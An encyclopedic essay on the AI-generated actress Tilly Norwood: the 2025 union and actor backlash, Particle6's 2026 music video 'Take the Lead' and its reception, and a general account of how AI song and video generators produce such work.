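# The AI actress Tilly Norwood and her music video "Take the Lead"

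## Who Tilly Norwood is and why Hollywood objected in 2025

Tilly Norwood is a fictional British actress in her twenties, created in 2025 by the London production company Particle6 using generative artificial intelligence. The character has a voice, an Instagram account, a short list of credits and a face that, according to the company, belongs to no real person. On 10 March 2026 Particle6 and its AI talent studio, Xicoia, released "Take the Lead", a debut single with a four-minute video in which the character sings a response to the people who had protested against it in autumn 2025. The protesters included film stars, working actors and unions in the United States, Britain and Canada, and their complaints were at least as much about consent and pay as about taste.

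Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of existing work and uses them to produce new text, images, sound or video. To build an image generator, roughly speaking, developers add random noise to a vast number of captioned images and repeatedly adjust the program's internal numbers until it can turn the noise back into a picture that fits the caption. A user then types a description, called a prompt, and the program turns pure noise into an image that nobody photographed. The program doesn't assemble faces from stored photographs, but it couldn't draw a face without having learned from photographs. Much of the dispute over Tilly Norwood is about which of those two facts matters more.

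Actors' unions call a character like Tilly Norwood a synthetic performer, meaning one made wholly with generative AI that is not a copy of any particular real person. They use a separate term, digital replica, for a copy of one real performer's face, body or voice. A studio that wants a digital replica of Emily Blunt has to negotiate with her, but with a synthetic performer there is no one who can refuse the part.

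Computer-made celebrities are older than the technology behind Tilly Norwood. The Japanese virtual singer Hatsune Miku has sold out concerts, and Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer from a Los Angeles start-up, fronted Prada campaigns and signed with Creative Artists Agency (CAA), one of Hollywood's biggest talent agencies. Neither caused nearly as much alarm as Norwood did in 2025. In The Ankler's *A Fascinating, Unsettling Conversation with Tilly Norwood’s Creator*, an onstage interview from Lisbon in November 2025, her creator said this was "because she looks more real."

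### Eline van der Velden and her company

That creator is Eline van der Velden, a Dutch actress, comedian and producer with a master's degree in physics from Imperial College London. She comes from Curaçao and moved to England at fourteen to study drama and musical theatre. Early in her career she worked in Los Angeles, where she took acting jobs, improvised at the Upright Citizens Brigade theatre and made YouTube sketches, according to Rottenberg's *Hollywood was built on movie stardom. AI is changing the rules* (Los Angeles Times, December 2025). Her best-known creation before Tilly Norwood was Miss Holland, a parody of beauty standards that won an online comedy prize in 2013 and later became a BBC Three series. Her comedy background is relevant because she has more than once defended a Tilly Norwood clip as satire.

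Van der Velden founded Particle6 in the mid-2010s to make short videos for broadcasters and online platforms. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, she concluded that the whole industry would turn to AI. By 2025, the company's website listed AI effects work for the BBC, Hearst Networks and Sky Kids. In February 2025, the company added an AI division, Xicoia, to design and manage synthetic characters for entertainment, advertising and social media. "It's not a talent agency," van der Velden told Rottenberg; she compared it to a studio with a stable of characters, like Marvel.

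Tilly Norwood was the first of them. Van der Velden said about 15 people worked on the character for six months and generated more than 2,000 visual versions. They tried nearly 200 names before finding one that suited the "English rose" look they wanted and that nobody else seemed to have. Ryan Reynolds later made a Mint Mobile advertisement with a real customer called Natalie "Tilly" Norwood, which van der Velden took as a compliment to the research because he had found only a Natalie nicknamed Tilly. At one point she considered making the character half robot. "It's like building a Barbie doll," she said. She described the work as self-funded and denied that any of a £120,000 British Film Institute grant to Particle6 had gone into it.

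Van der Velden's explanation for creating Tilly Norwood has varied. She told Rottenberg it was a creative itch. In Lisbon she called it "an IP play", meaning that the company wanted to own a character and make money from it, and said she hoped somebody would eventually want to buy it. On the character's official website in 2026, Particle6 described Tilly as "an awareness project", built because film-makers could not see how far the technology had advanced and would not have read another report about it. The commercial explanation fits what van der Velden was telling the trade press in the summer of 2025, before anyone had protested. The awareness explanation seems to have come later, though a person can want both to sell a character and to startle an industry.

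### "AI Commissioner"

Tilly Norwood first appeared publicly on 30 July 2025 in "AI Commissioner", a comedy sketch in which every performer was AI-generated. The makers used ten AI tools, and ChatGPT wrote the script. In the sketch and accompanying clips, Norwood smiles on a red carpet and breaks down in tears on a talk-show sofa.

Reviewers hated it, and most of them wrote about it some weeks later, when Tilly Norwood had become news. Stuart Heritage of The Guardian granted that it was technically competent but found it "relentlessly unfunny", and noticed that the character's teeth kept blurring into one white block. Joshua Wolens of PC Gamer found the mouth movements so exaggerated that the skeleton seemed about to leave the body. William Hughes of The A.V. Club complained of the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human. Other clips placed the character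 in mock trailers for science fiction, fantasy, horror and action films, and one parodied a jeans advertisement by the actress Sydney Sweeney.

All of this was little to judge an actress by. ProVideo Coalition, a trade site for video production, pointed out that there were very few clips, that almost none had speech, and that they did not connect with one another. A convincing shot of a face on a red carpet does not show that the character can sustain a three-minute scene with another performer, which is most of what a film actor does.

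Particle6's ambitions for Tilly Norwood went far beyond what the evidence supported. In July, van der Velden told the trade magazine Broadcast International that the company hoped to make the character "the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman". VICE's *Meet Tilly Norwood, the AI Actress Making Hollywood Very Nervous* and many others repeated the remark. She also said that creativity no longer needed to be "boxed in by a budget". By September, The Telegraph had reported Particle6's claim that using the character could cut production costs by 90%.

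That figure is hard to reconcile with what van der Velden said in Lisbon about six weeks later. She said there that AI could save 50% of the budget and 50% of the time on a film or television series. Productions would use AI for the establishing shots and animal shots on their shot lists, leaving more money for scenes with actors. The only 90% she mentioned was a possible cut in carbon footprint. Perhaps the first budget figure was for a production with a synthetic cast and the second for an ordinary production with AI scenery. Both are the seller's estimates, and Jessica Karl of Bloomberg noted that AI is itself expensive to generate. But an actor who read the first figure in a newspaper had good reason to think the savings would come from replacing actors.

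### The Zurich Summit

The sketch alone had not caused a scandal, but van der Velden's appearance at the Zurich Summit, an industry meeting attached to the Zurich Film Festival, did. She officially announced Xicoia there on 27 September 2025. She also joined a panel with Verena Puhm of the video-generation company Luma AI, where the two suggested that media companies were quietly taking up AI and would soon admit it. Van der Velden said studios had resisted in February but had dropped their objections by May. She then said that several talent agencies were considering representing Tilly Norwood. According to Smith (2025), in *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood*, she expected to announce an agency "in the coming months".

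This remark did the damage because an agency's job is to find work for performers and negotiate their pay, in return for a commission. An agency that signed a synthetic performer would be making its own clients compete with one that never needs time off.

Deadline, one of Hollywood's main trade publications, ran the story under the headline "Talent Agents Circle AI Actress Tilly Norwood". Vulture, New York magazine's culture site, wrote that Deadline had called the agencies' interest a revelation and published it as fact without verifying it, and that the claim had then "metastasized into a full-fledged cyberpunk news cycle". The criticism is fair, because the source for the interest was Norwood's creator, who had a commercial interest in the character and named no agency. When The Ankler asked her in November about CAA, WME and UTA, the three major agencies, she declined to comment but said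 that discussions were continuing. She added that she had not thought the idea controversial, since CAA had signed the virtual influencer Lil Miquela in 2020.

The two agencies that spoke publicly, Gersh and WME, said they would not sign the character. TheWrap later wrote that agencies "quickly shut the door". Far Out's *Tilly Norwood creator claims AI actors are “more ethical” than humans* appears to be mistaken in reporting that the character secured representation before the union condemned it.

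Emily Blunt learned about Tilly Norwood during a Variety podcast and said, "Good Lord, we're screwed." When told that the aim was another Scarlett Johansson, she replied that there already was one. Melissa Barrera hoped that every actor at the agency responsible would leave it, and Kiersey Clemons and Natasha Lyonne also suggested a boycott. Others joked about it, including Lukas Gage, who claimed that he had worked with Tilly Norwood and that she was a nightmare who could not hit her mark. Van der Velden told Rottenberg that she realized how serious things had become when the death threats came.

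### What the actors objected to

The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, said in a statement on 30 September that Tilly Norwood "is not an actor, it's a character generated by a computer program", and that the program was trained on the work of countless professional performers "without permission or compensation". The British union Equity and the Canadian union ACTRA also condemned the character. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, told the Los Angeles Times that performers must know when their work goes into such systems, give permission, and be bargained with over its use.

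SAG-AFTRA was almost certainly right, in general terms, that the AI tools behind Norwood were trained on performers' unlicensed work. The union did not show which performances had gone into which tool, and outsiders usually cannot, because few AI companies publish what they train on. But van der Velden did not deny the claim. In Lisbon she said that the models "train on vast amounts of data" and agreed that the material should be "properly licensed and paid for". The union's phrase "stolen performances" implies that using unlicensed work is theft, which was a question for the courts. Lawsuits over the training data of Suno, the music service used for the song, raise the same question.

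The Ankler's introduction to the interview credits van der Velden with working "only with licensed material", but her own words in the interview do not support this. She said her team never mentions copyrighted material in a prompt and starts from what she called wholly original thoughts. This is a sensible precaution against generating somebody else's character, but it does not change what the tools had already been trained on. On the union's first and strongest point, the two sides were closer than the public dispute suggested. Van der Velden agreed that performers ought to be paid, but she went on using tools whose makers, as far as she could say, had not yet settled the matter.

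Mara Wilson, who starred in *Matilda* as a child, raised a related objection, asking about "the hundreds of living young women whose faces were composited together" and why nobody could have hired one of them. Van der Velden told Rottenberg that people imagine one actress's eyes and another's mouth, and "that's not how it works at all". She is technically right, but Wilson's question still applies because it was really about why the industry should learn from women's faces and then do without the women.

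The Scottish actress Briony Monroe alleged that Particle6 had modelled the character on her likeness and mannerisms, and said she was consulting Equity. In October the Nashville musician Stella Hennen posted a side-by-side comparison on TikTok and called the character her doppelgänger. Verdict reports that Hennen worried about what her AI double might be made to do on screen.

The evidence in both cases was resemblance, which is weak here because a team that picks from 2,000 versions of a conventionally pretty young Englishwoman will end up with a face that looks like quite a few real people. The fact that two women recognised themselves in the same face also counts slightly against either of them being the model. Van der Velden said that the team had tried to make a wholly original character and that the union's suggestion of borrowed likenesses was "not necessarily true", which is an oddly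 soft denial. The allegation is neither proved nor refuted, though a record of the prompts and of any reference pictures could settle it.

The first concern most actors raised was losing work. A 2024 study cited by Michigan Public (2025) predicted that generative AI would consolidate, replace or eliminate a little over 20% of American film, television and animation jobs by 2026, but it did not look at actors separately. Los Angeles had lost 41,000 entertainment jobs in two years, which explains the mood, but strikes and a long fall in production came in the same period, so the figure does not show that AI was the cause. The producer Charlie Fink expected "a ton of synthetic actors", though not in the best films, and background and voice actors looked more exposed than stars. In October, the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary argued that productions should replace background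 actors with AI, saying they could use a hundred "Norwell Tillies" and nobody would notice.

The University of Melbourne's *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?* extended the worry to film crews. If audiences accepted AI characters, entry-level and mid-level acting jobs might go first, and much of the crew might go with them because a character with no body needs no make-up, costume, lighting or set.

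Van der Velden told Rottenberg that she knew of nobody who had lost an acting job to AI, and that Tilly Norwood "certainly hasn't taken anyone's job". That is probably true of one character with a handful of clips. The unions answered that one would not expect to see such losses, because actors lose the work through auditions that never take place rather than by being fired. A commercial uses a synthetic face, digital doubles fill a crowd scene, or a project with a human cast loses out to a cheaper one. These losses are real but very hard to count, so the unions cannot put a number on them, and the absence of known victims does not show that there are none.

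She also argued that AI could help productions that are short of 20 or 30% of their budget and would normally cut the expensive scenes or collapse. If AI supplies those scenes, the film gets made and its actors get paid. This argument is fair for scenery and effects but much weaker for a synthetic actress, whose obvious use is to replace a person. Futurism's *Acting Out* reports that the actor Abraham Lim made this objection under the creator's Instagram statement. Lim wrote that giving Norwood an agency contract or a part in any production would by itself replace other actors, whatever the creator intended.

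SAG-AFTRA also said that the character "has no life experience to draw from, no emotion", and that, from what the union had seen, audiences were not interested. Nobody disputes that the character lacks life experience and emotion, but it is less clear what follows from that. Cartoon characters have no life experience either, and people cry at cartoons because writers, animators and voice actors have put their own experience into them.

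In her Instagram statement after Zurich, van der Velden called the character "a creative work—a piece of art" and asked people to judge AI characters "as part of their own genre" rather than compare them to human actors. *Support Artists Not Algorithms*, a law review article on the affair, records her comparison with animation, puppetry and computer-generated imagery, all of which gave storytellers something new without abolishing actors. In Lisbon she described three genres: traditional film and television, animation, and an "AI genre" very close to animation, "where we think she should stay". The earlier talk of Tilly as the next Scarlett Johansson now carried the qualifier "of the AI genre".

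The comparison with puppetry fits some AI productions better than others. A puppeteer moves the puppet by hand, so the audience is watching a person's timing. In "AI Commissioner", a chatbot wrote the lines and software generated the performances, while people described what they wanted and chose among the results. Van der Velden says that choosing is hard and takes taste, and the 2,000 discarded versions of Tilly support her claim. But the union's objection was about acting, and choosing among results is closer to casting and directing.

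The evidence in 2025 was too weak to show whether audiences would accept the character. Reviews of the sketch were terrible, but it was only one sketch, and badly written. The character's Instagram account had 50,000 followers by 3 October, but after a week of worldwide headlines this may have reflected only curiosity. *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood Isn’t Real, But Could Present Real Problems* (2025), an academic's view from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, doubts that the character can connect with people, because actor and audience must both experience something in the exchange. It allows that Generation Alpha, the children now growing up alongside AI, may feel differently.

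Some critics also objected that the first famous synthetic performer was a pretty young woman. The actor Chelsea Edmundson was "not surprised" that the industry had started with one it could "fully control". In November the actress Jameela Jamil called it "deeply disturbing" to create "a teenage-looking girl who can't say no to a type of sex scene" and who could not advocate for herself. Van der Velden gives the character's age as 24. The Contrarian's *Split Screen* said the character made explicit Hollywood's long-standing taste for compliant young actresses.

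The objection does not depend on whether the character can suffer or has rights, because it concerns real actresses. An actress who refuses a scene can limit what gets made because the production needs her. A performer that accepts everything weakens the bargaining position of those who don't. The critics could also point to Particle6's own jokes. In one clip, an AI-generated executive says of Tilly Norwood that he loves it because "she'll do anything I say". Sophie Maddocks, who studies image-based abuse, noted in Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Answers* that the company advertised the character as "always ready to perform" and that its promotional video contained a joke about consent. Maddocks saw this as part of a culture that treats women's non-consent as a fetish.

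When The Ankler's interviewer raised the executive's line, van der Velden said that she came from comedy and satire. Satire of sleazy executives is a respectable genre, and her defence is believable given Miss Holland. On nudity, she said that the character needed guardrails, morals and values, as a child does, and that the owner of any intellectual property would want to be in control and decide whether to allow it. That may well lead to decent decisions, but it also confirms Jamil's complaint, since the owner is the one who says yes or no.

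### From "no roles" to "own your AI actor"

Van der Velden's position hardened over the autumn. She said producers and executives had written to her privately, and several wanted the character for traditional films or series. She turned them down, including an offer to star in a feature film with real actors, because "that's not what Tilly was made for". In December, TheWrap reports, she vowed that Tilly Norwood would take no roles from real actors. TheWrap calls this backtracking, an accurate description given her July remark about Johansson and Portman.

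The promise addressed the fear about jobs more directly than the talk of art and genres had, but it covered less than it seemed to. It applied to one character, while van der Velden had told Deadline in November that she planned 40 more. It also depended on the owner, who hoped to sell. And it didn't define a real actor's role, which matters once the character has a film of its own. Particle6 announced such a film, *Misaligned*, in July 2026.

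By early 2026 van der Velden had a different argument, which is the one behind the song. On 22 January, the day of the Oscar nominations, Tilly Norwood's Instagram account posted a picture of her at a podium with an award, congratulating the nominees. Around this time van der Velden published an opinion essay, in Variety according to Far Out. The Drop's *Particle6 AI actor Tilly Norwood stars in musical comedy video* (2026) reports that "Take the Lead" was inspired by "a recently published essay" by her, and *AI ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood is now a ‘singer’* also traces the song to an essay. Neither gives the essay's title, but it is very probably the Variety one, because the dates fit and its message matches that of the song, which Particle6 billed as an anthem "calling on actors to embrace AI as their next creative superpower".

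In the essay, van der Velden starts from the premise that AI is here to stay and tells actors to "future-proof" themselves by developing their own AI actors. Vitrina's *Tilly Norwood Creator Doubles Down on AI ‘Actors’*, an automatically generated digest and so only a rough guide, lists the steps. An actor's AI character can be a digital twin, which is van der Velden's term for an AI version of an actor that the actor owns, performs through and licenses out. It can also be somebody new, so that age and looks no longer limit the parts a person can play. The actor either animates the character or uses performance capture, in which a computer records a person's movements and expressions and transfers them to a digital character. Van der Velden argues that ownership and consent determine whether this is ethical, and that performers who own their AI actors collect the money.

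In the claim that made the headlines, she then argues that acting through AI is "more ethical" than traditional acting, which she says "demands that performers put their bodies and sometimes their mental health on the line". Performers do dangerous things, and strangers scrutinize their faces as they age. In her view, a digital character can take on the danger and scrutiny while the actor focuses on the storytelling. In Lisbon she had only hinted at this, as a thought experiment for the audience, and the interviewer had suggested child actors and animals as examples.

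The essay's argument has some merit. Nobody should miss the days when a stunt could cripple someone, and a seventy-year-old actor who can play thirty gains a longer career. The essay also answers the consent objection, at least for likenesses, which the "it's a piece of art" defense never did. Its weakness is that it considers only actors who have digital twins. In Lisbon, Van der Velden gave the example of a performer whose digital twin shoots a commercial while the performer works on two films elsewhere, which, she said, might increase "the income of those actors". But without the twin, another actor would have got the commercial. Owning a twin also doesn't resolve the objection about performers whose work trained the software that animates it. And the advice comes from the head of a company that was, by her own account, already building digital twins for "top talent".

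To show that real acting is involved, the essay cites Andy Serkis, who played Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings*, and Zoe Saldaña in *Avatar*. Both gave full performances that computers turned into other characters, and hardly anyone would say they weren't acting. The comparison fails as a defence of the Tilly Norwood of 2025, because no actor performed her part in "AI Commissioner". Particle6 says performance capture became available to it only in 2026. Van der Velden acted out the part herself for "Take the Lead".

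## What the song and the video say

Particle6 released "Take the Lead" on Tuesday 10 March 2026, five days before the 98th Academy Awards, and deliberately linked the two. The press release, Particle6's *AI SUPERSTAR TILLY NORWOOD DROPS DEBUT MUSICAL COMEDY VIDEO* (2026), opens with Hollywood preparing to celebrate the world's best actors, then describes Tilly Norwood as "stepping back into the spotlight". In the caption under the YouTube video, the character can't wait to go to the Oscars and asks about "free valet parking for my flamingo". Gizmodo's *AI-Generated ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood Drops a Music Video Ahead of the Oscars* raised the possibility that this was a hint that Norwood would appear at the ceremony in some form. Particle6 may just have timed the release well, since entertainment reporters were writing about actors all week and Norwood, who had never been in a film, had no other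 way to be included in that coverage.

The timing also affected how people heard the song. Popverse's *AI "actress" Tilly Norwood releases music video shaming actors for hating AI* called it remarkably tone-deaf to lecture actors in the week everyone else was honouring them.

Particle6 also promised Norwood's acting debut for later in the year and presented the video as a first glimpse of the "Tillyverse", a planned fictional world in which the company's AI characters live, interact and work.

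### From a London rooftop to the clouds

The video lasts four minutes and sixteen seconds. Before the music starts, a card credits the production to "18 real humans", including costume designers, prompters, editors and an actor. The actor is van der Velden. The card ends with "No flamingos were harmed in the process," according to *AI ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood is now a ‘singer’*. Film Stories guessed in *The gates of hell have cracked open* that the company included the card to head off more anger.

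Norwood then appears above London, singing to the camera with the sun low behind her. Short scenes follow her rise to fame. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood Drops Dreadful Music Video* lists rooftops, a bathtub, city streets and a limousine. Norwood also strides down the corridor of a data centre. At the second chorus, where the key changes, she is on stage in a packed stadium. She signs autographs, poses for selfies, chats on a talk show and swings from a disco ball.

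The video then "drops acid", as Mouriquand puts it in *Controversial AI 'actor' Tilly Norwood releases the worst song you've ever heard*. Norwood rides an inflatable pink flamingo through the sky, among cities built on clouds. There are pink dolphins and an airliner with "Tilly Air" painted on its side.

Some images in the video refer to the events of 2025. A newspaper front page carries the character's photograph under the headline "WHO NEEDS HER?" Dollar bills fall from above, presumably to match a lyric about money. Norwood rides through a pink wall when she sings about breaking one down.

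Most of the scenes, though, show fame that the character did not have. Mary McNamara, a culture critic at the Los Angeles Times, thought this worked against the company. In *Tilly Norwood music video is so bad*, she pointed out that Tilly Norwood can never walk through London, sign autographs or perform to a live crowd, because an AI performance exists only on a screen. That is a good objection to the video's story, but it has less force against Particle6's plans, which were for screens anyway.

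### The argument in the lyrics

In the opening verse, Norwood complains that when people talk about her, they don't see "the human spark" behind the code. She sings that she is "just a tool" but has "got life", and that she "didn't come from nowhere". In other lines, she says she came from "taste and time" and "a human touch". This closely resembles van der Velden's statement in the press release that great AI content takes "good ideas, taste, direction, judgement and time".

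The verse is a fair description of the video, since eighteen people did work on it, but it mostly doesn't answer the protests. SAG-AFTRA had complained on behalf of the performers whose work had trained the software, not that there were no people behind Tilly Norwood, and the union could have used the line about not coming from nowhere to make its own case.

The chorus moves from defence to recruiting actors. They should "take the lead", "plant the seed" and build their own, and then they will be free. TheWrap's *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood Makes Debut in Music Video About Her Backlash* takes "your own" to mean either an AI copy of the actor or a new AI character, the two options in van der Velden's essay from the winter. The freedom is probably also the one described in the essay, from the limits of age, looks and physical risk.

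The next line is "We can scale, we can grow". Start-up founders use "scale" to mean increasing sales much faster than costs. It is an odd word for a show tune, but it fits a digital character, which can work on several productions at once. In *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Drops a Video*, the music critic Ted Gioia (2026) called the lyrics "a sort of Internationale for venture capitalists", a reference to the socialist anthem.

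The chorus also includes the warning "don't fall behind" and ends with "AI's not the enemy, it's the key", the slogan Particle6 put at the top of its press release. TheWrap found this part of the song a bit menacing.

The warning is hard to reconcile with the press release, in which van der Velden repeats that the point of Tilly Norwood was never to "take anyone's job". If AI characters take no work from actors, an actor who ignores them should have nothing to worry about. The two statements are consistent if the danger comes from other actors, who have built AI characters and can now do more work than those who haven't. This is probably what van der Velden means, but actors without AI characters could still lose work.

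Norwood also answers her critics more directly. She sings that they think she is "just a dollar dream" but there is more to her, and "I'm not a puppet, I'm the star". The critics had some grounds for thinking of her as a commercial project, since van der Velden herself had called the character "an IP play".

Another line takes up the essay's point about ownership, calling AI "a chance to own what we impart". "Impart" is there for the rhyme, but the meaning is clear enough: performers who put something of themselves into a digital character should own the result. Merkel's *"Take the Lead" by Tilly Norwood Lowers the Bar for AI Entertainment* cites the next couplet, about "creation's crown" and being "both up and down", as an example of AI writing that almost makes sense.

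Towards the end, Norwood returns to the insults, singing that people call her fake. She answers, "But I am still human, make no mistake", and says her soul is in every move she makes. In the last verse, she tells the listener to seize power, take the stage and not hesitate.

### "Just a tool" and "still human"

A mere tool is not human, so if the same singer means both lines, at least one must be false. Most reviewers concluded that the second was. AIChief's *AI Actor Tilly Norwood's Song Crowned 'Worst Ever'*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch review, rejects it as untrue. Its sharper criticism is that pop songs usually describe something the listener has felt, and no listener has felt what it is like to be dismissed for being an AI.

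The lines make more sense if the "I" is sometimes Van der Velden, who played Tilly Norwood through performance capture. Coming from her, "I am still human" is literally true. The line about her soul is also more or less true, because it is about movement, and she provided the movement. The word "still" fits a person inside a digital costume better than it fits a program, which was never human. McNamara comes close to this reading when she says that the eighteen people on the opening card supply the subtext for the "human" line.

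This interpretation also fits the essay's case for acting through an AI character, and van der Velden's comment in the press release that performance capture had let her "fully inhabit" the part. On this interpretation, the song is about how a human performer could feel when audiences refuse to notice the person behind a synthetic face.

But the lyrics don't stick to it. Van der Velden is not a tool. The more of the performance that comes from her, the less sense it makes for the character to deny being a puppet, because a figure that moves as a hidden performer moves is very much like one. Van der Velden herself had compared AI characters to puppetry in 2025. McNamara compares the character to Charlie McCarthy, the ventriloquist's dummy, who could not have had a career or an agent without Edgar Bergen, the man who spoke for him.

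Particle6 wanted Tilly Norwood to be a star in her own right, and it also wanted credit for the people who made her. The company could defend either position, but the lyrics switch between them, sometimes within a single line. A listener who doesn't know about the performance capture can't tell who is speaking.

### Which actors?

The chorus begins by addressing "Actors", but the song's last line begins "AI Actors, we create our fate". Reviewers therefore disagreed about whom Norwood was singing to.

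Most commentators thought Norwood was singing to human actors. McNamara and Popverse interpreted the song that way, and TechRadar's *Tilly Norwood's music video is so bad* tentatively suggested that it was aimed at the actors who were angry about the character's existence. The chorus supports this reading, because "Build your own" is advice that a synthetic performer, which can't own anything, couldn't follow. The warning about falling behind also makes sense only if the listener has a career to lose.

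AIChief instead takes the closing lines as proof that the song is a rallying cry from one AI actor to the rest, urging them to join together against the humans who look down on them. Gizmodo offers this as a possible second reading, in which Norwood calls on AI actors to rise up and replace people. The last line is the main evidence, but the pronouns also support this reading, because the song calls the character's doubters "they" from the first line onwards and calls those who can scale and grow "we".

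There is little doubt that Particle6 meant the song for human actors. The press release aims it at "actors everywhere", and the British trade magazine Broadcast reported it as an attempt to convince them. "AI Actors" in the last line may well mean human actors who have taken the song's advice and now perform through AI characters. The press release uses similar language when it calls van der Velden the "real-life actor behind the AI actor". So the last verse could be addressed to the same people as the chorus.

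Still, the misreading was easy to make, and Particle6 had itself to blame. The company had spent months presenting Tilly Norwood as "the world's first AI actor", so anybody who hears the words "AI Actors" from that character will think of others like it. A synthetic performer saying "we" to human actors was bound to annoy some of them. "Please stop addressing them like you're their equal," Mouriquand wrote about the chorus. The same words would have been ordinary career advice if van der Velden had said them in person, as one actor talking to others.

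### How much of it is a joke?

Particle6 called the video a "musical comedy" and listed a comedy writer among the crew. The press release describes Norwood as cheeky and includes a joke that not needing to breathe is handy for a song that some might call "unsingable". The video also has plenty of gags. Geo News' *Tilly Norwood AI ‘actress' debuts music video ‘Take The Lead'* reports that Norwood fails a CAPTCHA, the test that websites use to tell people from programs, and that a fan holds up a sign promising to eat all her cookies. TechRadar mentions a giant plate of cookies that Norwood casually throws away. The cookies are presumably a pun on the small tracking files that websites ask visitors to accept or reject.

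Much of the rest looks like a parody of pop videos. Film Stories spotted a reference to Miley Cyrus, probably the disco ball, since Cyrus swung on a wrecking ball in one of her videos. Mouriquand saw references to Taylor Swift in the stadium and to Katy Perry in the costumes.

A few writers took the song or the video as comedy. Film Stories hated the song but described it as "a joking attempt" to answer the previous year's rage. Derho (2026), whose *Take the Lead* is so favourable that it reads like promotion, thought the song met the controversy "with a wink and a melody". Awesome iTV's *AI Actor Tilly Norwood’s ‘Take the Lead’ Sparks Hollywood Debate* went furthest and called the video "more of a satire", but the site is minor and the piece gives no reasons.

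Nearly everyone else took the video at face value. TechRadar found "programmed sincerity" in it, and Mouriquand considered it propaganda. Tangermann, in *The AI-Generated Tilly Norwood Just Dropped the Worst Music Video*, saw an executive desperately trying to convince the public of AI's merits. C21Media's *New Particle6 video starring much-maligned AI actress Tilly Norwood slated by viewers* repeated the "musical comedy" label but still treated the video as a failed attempt at persuasion. Popverse found satire in the video but thought it was inadvertent.

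These reviewers missed some jokes. TechRadar complained that Norwood sings without blinking and at times without breathing, but the company had already joked about her not breathing in its own press release. The same review noted that she inhales in the middle of her last big note, which was presumably a mistake. The failed CAPTCHA matters more, because it is hard to believe that the people who put it in the video expected anyone to take "I am still human" literally.

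But the reviewers were right on the main point. Nearly all the jokes are in the pictures, the opening card and the caption rather than the lyrics. The obvious target for satire here would be the sort of AI enthusiast who tells worried actors that they must evolve or fall behind, but the lyrics don't mock that person. The chorus gives the same advice that van der Velden had given in earnest in her essay, and the company used the chorus's last line as a slogan. The video sets this sincere advice among visual jokes such as the flamingos. Plenty of musical comedies also put a sincere song in a silly setting, and McNamara compared Norwood's delivery to a Disney princess's big number.

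## How the song and the video were made

Particle6 generated the song, including the vocals, with Suno, an AI service that produces complete songs from text instructions and lyrics. For the video's images, it used several other AI tools, which it did not name in its announcements. The Drop reports that the company described these tools as "readily available" and said it combined them with its own proprietary process. Van der Velden played Norwood through performance capture.

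Eighteen people worked on the production, and Broadcast lists eleven of their jobs. Most are standard production jobs: a director, an executive producer, set and costume designers, an editor, a comedy writer, an actor, and an assistant and a co-ordinator in the production office. The other two, a "creative prompter" and a "creative technologist", are AI roles. The list includes no composer, lyricist, singer or musician. It may be incomplete, but the company was keen to stress the human work behind the video and would probably have mentioned a songwriter if it had one. The tune and the singing are therefore presumably Suno's. The words could have come from the comedy writer, van der Velden, a chatbot or Suno itself, which can also write lyrics.

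Some of the coverage got the method wrong. The headline of marsmag's *'AI Is Not the Enemy!' AI Avatar Begs for Acceptance* calls the result a "Suno Music Video". That may be shorthand, but Suno supplied only the song. TheWrap reported on the day of release that the video was "created entirely using AI tools", which leaves out van der Velden, whose movements drive the character. A few days later TheWrap interviewed her and explained that she had "played" Norwood, making the character "less of a wholly 'synthetic' actor than before".

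Only part of what appears on screen can be credited to her. Nobody played the people in the stadium crowd, and Particle6 has not said how many of Norwood's shots began as a filmed performance.

### From lyrics to a finished song

Suno has not published the design of its song models, but the general method is well known because other developers have published theirs. The user types in lyrics and a description of the style. Particle6 hasn't released the instructions it used, but it calls the song a "pop-meets-musical-theatre anthem", which is roughly how a user would describe the style.

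Raw audio contains too much data for a program to compose directly. A CD stores 44,100 measurements a second for each channel, so a four-minute song needs more than ten million. Developers therefore first build a codec, which is a pair of programs. One compresses sound into a short series of codes, and the other turns the codes back into sound. At a typical 50 steps a second, four minutes of music becomes 12,000 steps with a few codes in each.

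The song model then works much as a chatbot does. It predicts which codes are likely to come next, based on the lyrics, the style description and the codes it has produced so far. Its developers trained it to do this on a huge number of recordings. It picks among the likely codes with some randomness, so the same request gives a different song each time. When the series of codes is complete, the codec turns it into sound.

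The program generates the tune, the voice and the band in one process, rather than writing a melody and then performing it. YuE, an openly published lyrics-to-song model from 2025, predicts the vocals and the accompaniment as two parallel streams, because loud accompaniment otherwise tends to drown out the words. Other systems start from noise and gradually clean it up, as image generators do, and Suno may well combine the two methods.

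Suno produces two versions of a song for each request and records which one the user prefers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). So somebody at Particle6 chose this version of "Take the Lead" over at least one other, though it is not known how many they generated.

TheWrap wrote that "Take the Lead" has the "tinny sound" common to AI songs. The codec is a likely cause, because it discards fine detail, much of it in the high notes and the hiss of consonants and cymbals, and replaces it with a plausible approximation when it rebuilds the sound.

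### From a description to a moving picture

A video generator also starts from noise, but it cleans up all the frames of a shot together. Eight seconds of film at 24 frames a second is 192 frames, and each frame has close to a million pixels even at modest resolution, so here too the developers start by compressing the data. Wan 2.1, a video model that the Chinese company Alibaba published in early 2025, works on a coarse grid in which each cell represents a block of video eight pixels wide, eight pixels high and four frames long. Each cell holds 16 numbers in place of the block's 768 colour values.

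Developers train such a model much as they train an image generator, but on captioned clips. To make a new shot, a user supplies a description and usually a still picture, either as the opening frame or to fix what the character looks like. The program fills the grid with noise and goes over it several dozen times, using the description and the still to remove a little noise each time. On every pass it compares cells across the picture and across time, which keeps Norwood looking like the same woman throughout the clip. After the last pass, it expands the grid into full frames.

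The program produces frames that look like footage of a woman standing on a rooftop, but it never builds the rooftop or the woman. Most video tools available in early 2026 made about five to fifteen seconds at a time, so a four-minute video takes dozens of clips, not counting discarded ones.

### Acting through a generated character

When Andy Serkis played Gollum, a computer recorded his movements and applied them to a three-dimensional digital figure that artists had built. The newer kind of performance capture doesn't need a three-dimensional figure. An actor performs in front of an ordinary camera, and software reduces each frame to a stick figure showing where the joints are and a compact description of the facial expression. The video generator takes both, along with a picture of the character, and produces frames in which the character has the stick figure's pose and the actor's expression.

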